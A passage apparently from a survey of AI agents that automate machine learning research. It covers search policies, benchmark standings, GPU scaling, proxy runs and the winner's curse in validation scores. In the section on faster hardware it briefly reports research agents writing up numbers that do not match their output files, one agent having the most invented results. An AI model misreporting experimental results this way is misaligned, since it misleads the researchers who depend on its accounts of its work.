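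The multi-step operators were ahead by 5.5 points after 3 hours but only by 2.3 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the outer loop, which passes the output and errors of one attempt to the next. This lets single-turn operators do the same debugging over several candidates, only more slowly. The differences are small compared with the standard errors. The standard errors probably include large variation between tasks, which affects both versions alike, so the gain may be more reliable than it looks. Still, three runs per task are too few to establish a gap of two or three points.

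The last row of the table is close to the best-of-N comparison that the early AIDE results lacked. In this version, each worker starts from scratch after every submission and never sees an earlier program. It was 7.8 points behind the full system after 24 hours and 10.8 points behind after 72. Building on earlier programs seems to help a good deal, although the rule for choosing among them has made little difference in the other experiments.

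### Sharing between branches

In an ordinary tree search, a program inherits code only from its ancestors. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, add links between branches, which turn the tree into a graph. Their agent uses these links when the search stalls:

- After three attempts in a branch without a new best score there, the model reviews that branch's recent history. Later in the run, it can also see the best programs from other branches.
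- After six steps without a new best score overall, the model starts a new branch that combines ideas from several others.

In a competition to identify birds from recordings, one branch had stalled with a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that treated both kinds of error alike. The model replaced it with another branch's loss function, which gives less weight to easy negative examples.

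MLEvolve also becomes greedier as it runs, so its elaborate policy ends up behaving much like a simple one. In the first half of its 12 hours, it selects programs by UCT with a falling exploration constant. It then begins to pick directly from the three best programs in the whole graph. From 70% of the way through, it does this in four selections out of five, with a 55% chance of picking the best program.

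When Du and colleagues replaced this whole search component with ordinary MCTS, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, a difference of three tasks out of 22. They then removed individual parts on nine tasks. The full agent won medals on six of them, compared with three without the review of a branch's own history and five without the references to other branches.

Each of these rates is a whole number out of 22 or 9, which suggests a single run per task. A loss of one medal in nine could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that sharing between branches helps. The result for a branch's own history is larger, but it seems to conflict with Toledo and colleagues' finding that AIDE did equally well without its memory. MLEvolve may use its history better, since it looks back when a branch is stuck rather than at every step, but it's hard to tell with so few runs.

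### When the model chooses its own branches

In AIDE, AIRA2 and MLEvolve, an outer program chooses which candidate to develop next. A capable model could make that choice itself, as a human competitor does.

Until recently this worked badly. In the 2024 tests, general-purpose agents often stopped long before their time ran out. The gap was still large in 2025. With o3, OpenAI's own agent had a medal rate of 6% on MLE-bench-30, while Toledo and colleagues' greedy agent reached 25.8%, although the two setups may have differed in other ways.

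Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, published newer results in October 2026. MLExpert is a model that they trained for machine learning tasks, and they also built a specialised harness. The harness stores every candidate in a tree and provides tools for listing earlier candidates, returning to one, or excluding one whose score looks unreliable. The model decides when to use these tools. Du and colleagues compared this harness with Claude Code and Codex, the general coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the medal rates on MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours per task:

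| Model | Specialised harness | General harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
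| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |

The general harness scored higher with three models, the same with one and lower with five. On average it scored only 2.2 points lower. For the five large models from other developers, every score is a whole number of tasks out of 22, so each probably comes from a single run. One task is worth 4.5 points, and for four of those five models the two harnesses' scores differ by one task or less.

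A strong model therefore seems to need little specialised support to manage its experiments on these tasks. However, the comparison doesn't show whether an outer search policy would help, because neither harness has one. MLEvolve does have one, and it also ran for 12 hours per task on one H200, so it allows a rough comparison. Its medal rate on the same 22 tasks was 80.3%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, against 77.3% for the best results in the table. But it used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this small gap may have nothing to do with the policy.

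The Lite tasks are also the easiest in the benchmark. MLEvolve's medal rate falls to 64.0% on medium-complexity tasks and 46.7% on high-complexity ones. An outer policy might be more useful on these harder tasks, but Du and colleagues tested the two harnesses only on the Lite tasks.

### The standings in late 2026

On all 75 tasks, Chen and colleagues' 70.7% is the highest 24-hour medal rate without known use of leaked labels. The following earlier results come from a comparison in the MLEvolve paper, with standard errors over repeated runs:

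| Agent | Search method | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Tree search with links between branches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% ± 0.8 |
| AIBuildAI | Several cooperating agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 63.1% ± 0.4 |
| MARS | MCTS that takes cost into account | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 56.0% ± 1.5 |
| FM-Agent | Evolutionary | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% ± 0.9 |
| AIRA-dojo | Greedy | o3 | 24 | 31.6% ± 0.8 |
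| ML-Master | MCTS | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% ± 0.8 |

The ranking follows the age of the models more closely than the type of search. The two MCTS agents are 27 points apart, and the lower-scoring one used a much older model.

Agents that use the same model can still score differently. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several agents that used Gemini 3.0 Pro on a single graphics processor for MLE-bench-30, with percentile ranks ranging from 54.1 for PiEvolve to 69.6 for FM-Agent 2.0. These agents differ in their prompts, memory and handling of scores as well as in their search policies, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

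The ranking of the top agents also depends on the measure. After 24 hours on MLE-bench-30, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher percentile rank than CobraAgent (81.5 against 72.7), but CobraAgent won medals in more of its runs (78.9% against 72.2%).

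## How many experiments can an agent run, and what do more of them buy?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time on compute-heavy tasks can test 1 to 20 candidates a day. With eight graphics processors (GPUs) running in parallel, it can test about eight times as many. The extra experiments improve the final solution, but each doubling improves it less than the one before, and the gains are much smaller if every experiment starts from scratch.

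### Where the time goes

Each candidate takes time to train and score, to wait for a free GPU, and to log. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) adds these times together as $\tau$ and gives the throughput of $N$ agents as

$$T(N) = \frac{N\eta}{\tau}$$

Here $\eta$ is the parallel efficiency, the share of the ideal $N$-fold speedup that the agents achieve. In one test, ten specialised agents completed 18.15 experiments an hour. That is about 80% of the ideal, so a single agent would have completed about 2.3 an hour.

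Those experiments were short. Training time depends mostly on the task and varies widely. The research system *Praxist* (2026) runs up to eight single-GPU experiments at once. Its budget for each experiment is 0.0075 GPU-hours (27 seconds) in one campaign and 18 GPU-hours in another. One GPU could run 3,200 of the 27-second experiments in a day, or a single 18-hour one.

When experiments are long, the language model's speed hardly matters. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents looked for better ways to train existing language models further. The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning. The campaign cost about \$11,800, of which 9% went to the agents' own use of language models and almost all the rest to GPUs.

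*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which the agent suspends itself when it submits a training job and resumes when the job ends, so it doesn't use tokens while it waits. This saves money, but getting more results per day requires more GPUs or shorter experiments.

### Eight workers instead of one

AIRA2 uses more GPUs. A central program, the orchestrator, keeps all the candidates and their scores and directs a pool of workers, each with its own GPU. When a worker finishes, the orchestrator records the score, picks a parent from all the candidates finished so far, and immediately gives the worker a new task.

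Many evolutionary searches instead proceed in generations, and every experiment in one generation has to finish before the next can start. Suppose seven of eight experiments take an hour and the eighth takes four. A search in generations finishes eight candidates in those four hours, and seven GPUs sit idle for three of the hours. AIRA2's pool would finish 29 candidates in the same time, if the new tasks also took an hour each. However, its orchestrator has to choose parents without knowing the results of the experiments still running.

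Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the size of the pool in the same MLE-bench-30 experiments that tested the multi-step operators, again with Gemini 3.0 Pro. These are the percentile ranks with standard errors:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
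| 8 GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |

Going from one GPU to four raised the percentile rank by 13 to 16 points at every time limit. Going from four to eight added 3 points after 3 hours and almost nothing after 24 or 72. Medal rates followed the same pattern, with 41% for one GPU, 56% for four and 58% for eight after 24 hours.

The extra hours helped partly because AIRA2 scores every candidate on the same hidden data. Without that protocol, its results did not improve between 24 and 72 hours.

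Eight GPUs also did better than one for the same number of GPU-hours. They were slightly behind while building an initial population, but led by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 after 96 and 7.5 after 144. The lead at 24 GPU-hours is smaller than the standard error of either result, so the growing gap is better evidence than that lead alone.

The larger pool's better result with the same total compute is surprising, because a single worker sees every result before it starts the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that more hours generally let an agent learn from its results more often, whereas more GPUs only let it try more things in each round. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the larger pool's advantage to diversity. Several workers can develop the same parent in different ways before any results come in, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one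 line of development.

This explanation is plausible, but AIRA2's rule for choosing parents may also have put the single worker at a disadvantage. The rule strongly favours the best candidates, and a less greedy one might suit a single worker better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the system for large budgets and that it may not be the best choice for one GPU.

The last row of the table shows the version without evolution, in which workers don't share results. It improved quickly but levelled off after about nine hours. Its final result was about the same as one GPU achieved with evolution, although it used eight times as many GPU-hours. The workers probably kept producing similar programs because none of them could see what had already been tried.

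### A formula for the returns

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. It predicts the percentile rank $P$ from the number of workers $N$ and the time $t$ in hours:

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631t + 1)\,\log_{10}(4.854N + 1)$$

The logarithms make each additional hour or worker count for less than the one before, and the fraction keeps $P$ between 0 and 100. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the average results ($R^2 = 0.98$).

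Suppose that a budget allows 24 GPU-hours. One worker could use them in 24 hours:

$$g = 0.973 \times 1.807 \times 0.767 = 1.35, \qquad P = 100 \times \frac{1.35}{2.35} \approx 57$$

Eight workers could use them in 3 hours:

$$g = 0.973 \times 0.949 \times 1.600 = 1.48, \qquad P = 100 \times \frac{1.48}{2.48} \approx 60$$

The observed values were 56.8 and 59.9. The two options give similar results, but eight workers deliver theirs 21 hours sooner.

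The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget of $C$ GPU-hours. Since $t = C/N$, the two terms $2.631t$ and $4.854N$ have a fixed product, and $g$ is largest when they are equal. This gives

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{2.631\,C}{4.854}}$$

rounded to a whole number. If the budget doubles, the agent should have about 1.4 times as many workers and run them for about 1.4 times as long. These are the formula's predictions for five budgets:

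| GPU-hours | Workers | Hours | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 6.0 | 61 |
| 48 | 5 | 9.6 | 66 |
| 96 | 7 | 13.7 | 70 |
| 192 | 10 | 19.2 | 74 |
| 384 | 14 | 27.4 | 77 |

The first doubling adds 5 points and the last adds 3. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the data stop at eight workers.

The formula can be wrong even within the range of the data. After 72 hours, it predicts that eight workers will score 3.6 points higher than four, but in the experiment four workers scored half a point higher. It also can't show whether the system has a ceiling below 100, because its designers assumed that $P$ approaches 100 with unlimited workers or time. All the data come from one agent on 30 public competitions.

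The numbers in the formula also change with the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues refitted it to Gemini 3.1 Pro using only runs with one and two workers, and left unchanged the number that governs the effect of additional workers (4.854). The new formula predicted the results for eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points, but its prediction for eight workers after 3 hours was about 62, and the actual result was 71.7. The formula's best number of workers for 192 GPU-hours also falls from 10 with the older model to 4 with the newer one.

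The newer model reached nearly the same score with much less compute. With eight GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71.7 in 3 hours, while Gemini 3.0 Pro took 24 hours to reach 71.8.

The time budget can also affect which search method looks best, so a short comparison can favour a method that would not win a longer one. When Toledo and colleagues compared their agents over 24 hours, there was a clear performance gap between greedy search and tree search after 3 hours but little after 10. Meaningful differences between the agents appeared again only after 19 hours.

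### Agents and human experts on the same budget

Agents can run experiments faster than people, but the lead this gives them has not always lasted. Jiang and colleagues report that in METR's 2024 tests on the seven tasks of RE-Bench, AIDE with o1-preview could write and test programs much faster than human experts and overtook them within about six hours. On one task, speeding up a low-level GPU program, it found a fast solution sooner than any of the nine experts did in 64 hours. On average, though, the experts later caught up.

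Jiang and colleagues blame AIDE's greedy policy, which may have settled on solutions that no small change could improve. METR (2026) offers another explanation. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it quickly runs out of them, and spending more on it then brings little. This would fit the finding that more elaborate search policies have helped only slightly.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested several models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The starting point was a March 2026 program that took 85.56 seconds. Based largely on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs about \$2,500 in human labour.

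After more than \$10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between \$0 and \$3,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs. In most runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup wasted many of them, because the agents had constant access to four multi-GPU machines. But it doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the horizons much, because the agents had nearly stopped making progress by the time they had spent most of the money.

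Newer models do better when the limit is GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same eight research tasks, with 40 hours on one H100 GPU for each attempt. The model or expert designed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them one at a time. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt.

The compute multiplier is the compute an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 4.8, one of the better models in METR's test, averaged 0.84.

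Newer models also improve their solutions late in a run more often. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution, compared with 43% of the runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This suggests that agents now run out of useful ideas later than they did in 2024. Every attempt ended at 40 GPU-hours, so the results don't show whether agents would keep improving with more time.

The two results are compatible. People had already spent a long time optimising the NanoGPT program, while Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were new and left a lot of room for improvement. METR also measured cost in dollars, and the many experiments its agents ran added up to a large bill.

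### When more experiments don't help

The number of experiments is a poor guide to progress if the agent learns little from each one. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 write and run its own code instead of going through the separate coding agent, and it did about three times as many training runs in the same 40 GPU-hours. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 in the usual setup, so the extra runs made no measurable difference. The agent also scored its work only about half as often, which may be part of the reason.

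An agent can also reason more between experiments. While an hour-long experiment runs, the model has an hour to analyse earlier results and plan the next test. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. They estimated that this made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute, and it raised the total cost by 53%. The efficiency benefit is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, but the multiplier rose with the amount of reasoning across four settings, from low effort to this one.

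Faster hardware can also fail to help. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out complete research projects and write papers about them. Repeating the projects on eight topics with an H100 instead of a slower GPU did not improve the papers. Their main weakness was a lack of experimental rigour, such as testing an idea on a single small dataset or reporting numbers that didn't match the output files. A faster GPU won't help an agent that leaves much of its time unused, and Kimi Code finished in about 4 hours on average, against 13 for Claude Code. Kimi Code also had the most invented results.

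This result may not apply to Kaggle-style searches, because writing a paper is a much looser task than raising a validation score. AIRA2's results show that more GPUs can help those searches, at least up to four GPUs.

### Shorter experiments

An agent can also get more results from the same GPU by making each experiment shorter, most simply by limiting how long a program may run. MLE-bench allows 9 hours per run, but Toledo and colleagues reduced this to 4 hours in AIRA-dojo. One GPU can therefore fit six runs into 24 hours instead of two. In preliminary tests, the shorter limit produced more working programs and made no difference to performance.

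A 4-hour limit still doesn't suit every task. A program that needs five hours counts as a failure, however good the resulting model would be, so the search comes to favor methods that train quickly. AIRA2, whose tasks are harder on average, went back to a 9-hour limit.

A short trial run can catch mistakes before they waste much compute. Meta's A-MLE runs each new program briefly and submits the full training job only if the program works. This use of a short run is low-risk because it only tests whether the code runs.

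A proxy run trains for less time, on less data or with a smaller network than the full experiment, and the agent uses its score to choose between candidates. The score can be far too low as long as it ranks the candidates correctly. Some findings from small-scale tests do hold at larger scales. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer first developed for the NanoGPT speedrun, is now widely used, although the contest's model is far smaller than any leading language model.

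Successive halving builds proxy runs into a schedule. It trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. Suppose there are eight candidates and each needs 8 hours of training:

| Round | Candidates | Train until | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 hour | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 hours | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 hours | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 hours | 4 |

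This takes 20 GPU-hours, compared with 64 for training all eight programs to the end. The total rises to 32 if each program has to start again every round instead of continuing from where it stopped.

The method can drop a candidate that would have won. In the dog-breed example, suppose a small network gets 80% after one hour and 82% after eight, while a large network gets 74% after one hour and 90% after eight. Choosing after one hour would keep the small network. Many programs also make much of their improvement when they lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so stopping early makes them look worse than they are. Using less data can cause similar errors, because a large network may memorise a small dataset and score below a simpler network that it would beat on the full data.

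AIRA2 came close to such an error in a competition to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. One of its workers gave the network an extra quantity to predict during training, and the validation score fell. A greedy policy would have gone back to the earlier program. The next worker saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the 9 hours available and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, which reached the bronze threshold, and later versions reached silver and then gold. The first score was therefore a bad reason to give up on that branch, although the example doesn't show how much the extra quantity contributed, since the model size and training time changed together.

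An agent can sometimes avoid both mistakes by watching the training curve, stopping runs that are clearly failing and extending those still improving. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely stopped a run for any reason other than a bug. It tended to put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to abandon a single idea. When Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down in advance what result would make it stop.

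If a search relies on proxy runs, training a few candidates both briefly and fully is a useful check that their ranking stays the same. Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, reduces the risk that short runs misrank candidates by repeating the procedure with different starting run lengths. Some of its schedules try many candidates very briefly, and others train a few candidates for much longer before dropping any.

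## Why does the best validation score overstate the best candidate?

A search returns the candidate with the highest validation score, and that score usually reflects luck as well as quality. The luck doesn't carry over to new data, so the candidate's test score tends to be lower. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. It occurs even when every individual score is unbiased, because the search tends to pick scores that happen to be too high.

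### Where the noise comes from

A validation score is noisy partly because the validation data are limited. If a program would label a share $p$ of all dog photographs correctly, its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen photographs has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The invented dog-breed search holds back 1,000 photographs. For a program with 87% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and halving it would take 4,000 photographs.

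A comparison between two programs is more precise if both are scored on the same photographs. An unusually easy set raises both scores, and only the photographs that one program gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. In the invented search, candidate 4 scored 87% and candidate 5 scored 86%. If there are 60 photographs that only one of them gets right, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that candidate 4 is better.

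Changing the data split between candidates adds noise to the comparison. If candidates 4 and 5 each used a different random tenth of the data for validation, as AIDE allows, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 1.5 points. The two networks would also have trained on slightly different sets of photographs.

Training is random too, because the random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights and the order of the examples each generally caused less than half as much.

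Whether the training seed or the choice of test examples adds more noise to a score depends on the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the ±3.4 points of error from the choice of questions. In *The Implementation Lottery*, by contrast, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for tabular data, and 69–83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds.

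An agent therefore has to measure the noise on its own task, for example by running an unchanged program several times. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran an unchanged program 693 times on a benchmark for fast model training. The study estimated that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

### How large is the winner's curse?

Suppose a search tests $K$ candidates once each. Their true scores vary around an average with standard deviation $s$, and each measured score contains independent noise with standard deviation $e$. Both follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. Luck that all candidates share, such as an easy validation set, moves every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking, so $e$ leaves it out. The size of the winner's curse then follows in three steps, a simplified version of the derivation by Hu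 and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*:

1. The true differences and the noise together give the measured scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$.
2. The highest of $K$ scores lies on average $\kappa$ of these standard deviations above the mean. Here $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.
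3. True differences account for a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the variance in the scores. On average, the same fraction of the winner's lead is real.

This gives

$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \kappa\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where both leads are over the average candidate. The difference between them, $\kappa e^2/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, is the winner's curse. If all the candidates are equally good, $s$ is 0 and the whole lead is luck. With three such candidates and one point of noise, the best score is on average 0.85 points too high.

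*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where a company might choose the project with the highest estimated value and then find the result disappointing.

Choosing the highest score is the best policy when all scores are equally noisy. Testing more candidates then raises the winner's expected true score, though the measured score overstates it by more. The choice gets worse when some candidates' scores are noisier than others. A program that trains unstably is more likely to get an extremely high score than a stable one of the same average quality, so the search tends to favour it. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't change the ranking. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least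 as much as lack of bias.

### More candidates or more repeats?

An agent with a budget of 64 runs could test 64 candidates once, or test 16 candidates four times each and average the scores. If the noise is independent between runs, four runs halve $e$. When the noise is larger than the real differences, with $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$ point, the true leads are

$$\text{64 once: } \frac{2.344 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 + 1}} \approx 0.52, \qquad \text{16 four times: } \frac{1.766 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25}} \approx 0.62$$

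With $s = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, the order reverses. These are the expected leads in points for four ways of spending the budget:

| Candidates × runs | Measured ($s=0.5$, $e=1$) | True ($s=0.5$, $e=1$) | Measured ($s=1$, $e=0.5$) | True ($s=1$, $e=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 2.62 | 0.52 | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| 32 × 2 | 1.79 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 16 × 4 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.45 | 1.40 |

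With 64 single runs, the measured lead is 2.62 points in both cases, although the true lead is four times as large in one as in the other. The agent can't tell from the scores alone which case it is in. To find out, it can run one program repeatedly to estimate $e$, then subtract $e^2$ from the variance of the candidates' scores to estimate $s^2$.

For this budget, running each candidate four times works better than running four times as many candidates once each when $e$ exceeds about 1.17 times $s$. Running each candidate twice works better than running twice as many once each when $e$ exceeds about 0.89 times $s$. As a rough rule, an agent should try more candidates while they differ by more than the noise, and repeat runs when they differ by less.

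Whether to test new candidates or repeat earlier ones can depend on the stage of the search. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the choice of hyperparameters caused most of the variation across a whole search, but that the best configurations scored much closer together. This favours testing many candidates once at first and repeating only the leaders later, because extra seeds can't make up for having explored too few options.

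*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. Its agents estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single run from programs they have run more than once. They accept a gain of more than $2\sigma$ immediately. For a smaller gain, they rerun the new program with another seed and accept it only if both runs beat the current best. The agents therefore repeat a run only when the result could change their decision. The $2\sigma$ threshold is less strict than it looks because the current best score is noisy too. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $1.4\sigma$, so a useless change would clear the threshold about 8% of the time if the current best has a typical score.

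Repeats also reduce only the noise that changes between runs. If an agent uses the same validation examples every time, changing the seed does not remove the error from those examples. Suppose this error makes up half of the noise variance in the case where $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$. Running 16 candidates four times each then gives a true lead of 0.47 points, less than the 0.52 from running 64 candidates once. This is one reason Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split, when averaging over several runs. Using the same series of splits for every candidate keeps the comparison fair.

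### When every choice uses the same validation data

The formula describes a single choice on fresh validation data, whereas a search makes hundreds of choices on the same data, and each score influences what the proposal model writes next.

Reuse is fairly harmless if someone fixes all the programs in advance. For $k$ such programs and $n$ validation examples, the probability that any accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

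$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the noise. With 1,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the scores of 64 programs are all within 6.3 points of the truth. For 6,400 programs, the margin is only slightly larger, at 7.9 points.

This guarantee fails when later programs depend on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained no signal. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their procedure kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on new data. The standard error for 10,000 examples is half a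 percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Each attribute was selected partly for its chance correlation with the holdout labels, and the classifier added up 500 of these small correlations.

One remedy is to reveal less about the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the same experiment.

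*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a similar method for competition leaderboards. The method publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. After $k$ submissions, its error is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas the worst-case error of Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

The worst case may be far from what happens in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the submissions to a real Kaggle competition. A language model that receives a score and proposes a new optimizer also gets much less information about the validation labels than a procedure that checks 10,000 attributes against them. The theory shows that a long search can badly overfit its validation data, but not how much a particular agent will.

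### Loops that rewrite their own prompts

Hu and Tang measured the combined effect of selection and reuse in AI systems that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen language model received its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored them on a small selection set, which it reused for all 20 rounds. Under the greedy rule, it adopted the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions.

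They ran the main experiment eight times per condition, on three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages by purpose) and GSM8K (school mathematics). These are the average results of the greedy loops in points, with the overstatement measured as the final selection score minus held-out accuracy:

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
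|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while their held-out accuracy fell slightly.

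One reason for the large errors is that most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse. If a change lowers accuracy by one point and the noise is also one point, the change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect is on average 1.5 points too high. A rule that keeps only apparent improvements therefore keeps harmful changes that scored well by luck.

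In the first round, when no earlier choice had used the selection set, the theory matched the data well on average. With 16 items in the selection set, the measured gains from adopted changes were 9.1 points too high, compared with 9.0 under the theory. The theory was less accurate for individual tasks, with errors of four to six points on two of them.

None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule based on estimates from pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1). Choosing a version on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). On TREC, a conventional significance test ended 7.4 points behind for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, compared with 41 under the greedy rule,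 and so missed most of the real improvements.

The rule based on pilot runs did help with isolated decisions on fresh data, beating greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing selection items makes greedy acceptance stricter than it appears, because a lucky version's inflated score is hard to beat and the loop then rejects many later changes. In one small test with three runs per condition, drawing new selection items every round removed this effect. The loops adopted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when they reused the items.

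*PACE* (2026) makes a stronger case for strict rules. In its experiments, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were not real improvements. Statistical tests adopted fewer than one change per run. The false changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did no net damage to the largest. The two sets of results are consistent if strict rules do little harm when there is almost nothing to find, and a lot when large improvements are available, as on TREC.

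Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, with a fixed budget of scored answers. On TREC, its real gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation items. The smaller set made each score much noisier but left budget for about ten times as many attempts, and the two effects roughly cancelled. GEPA's reported gain with 16 items was 38.8 points, about twice the real one.

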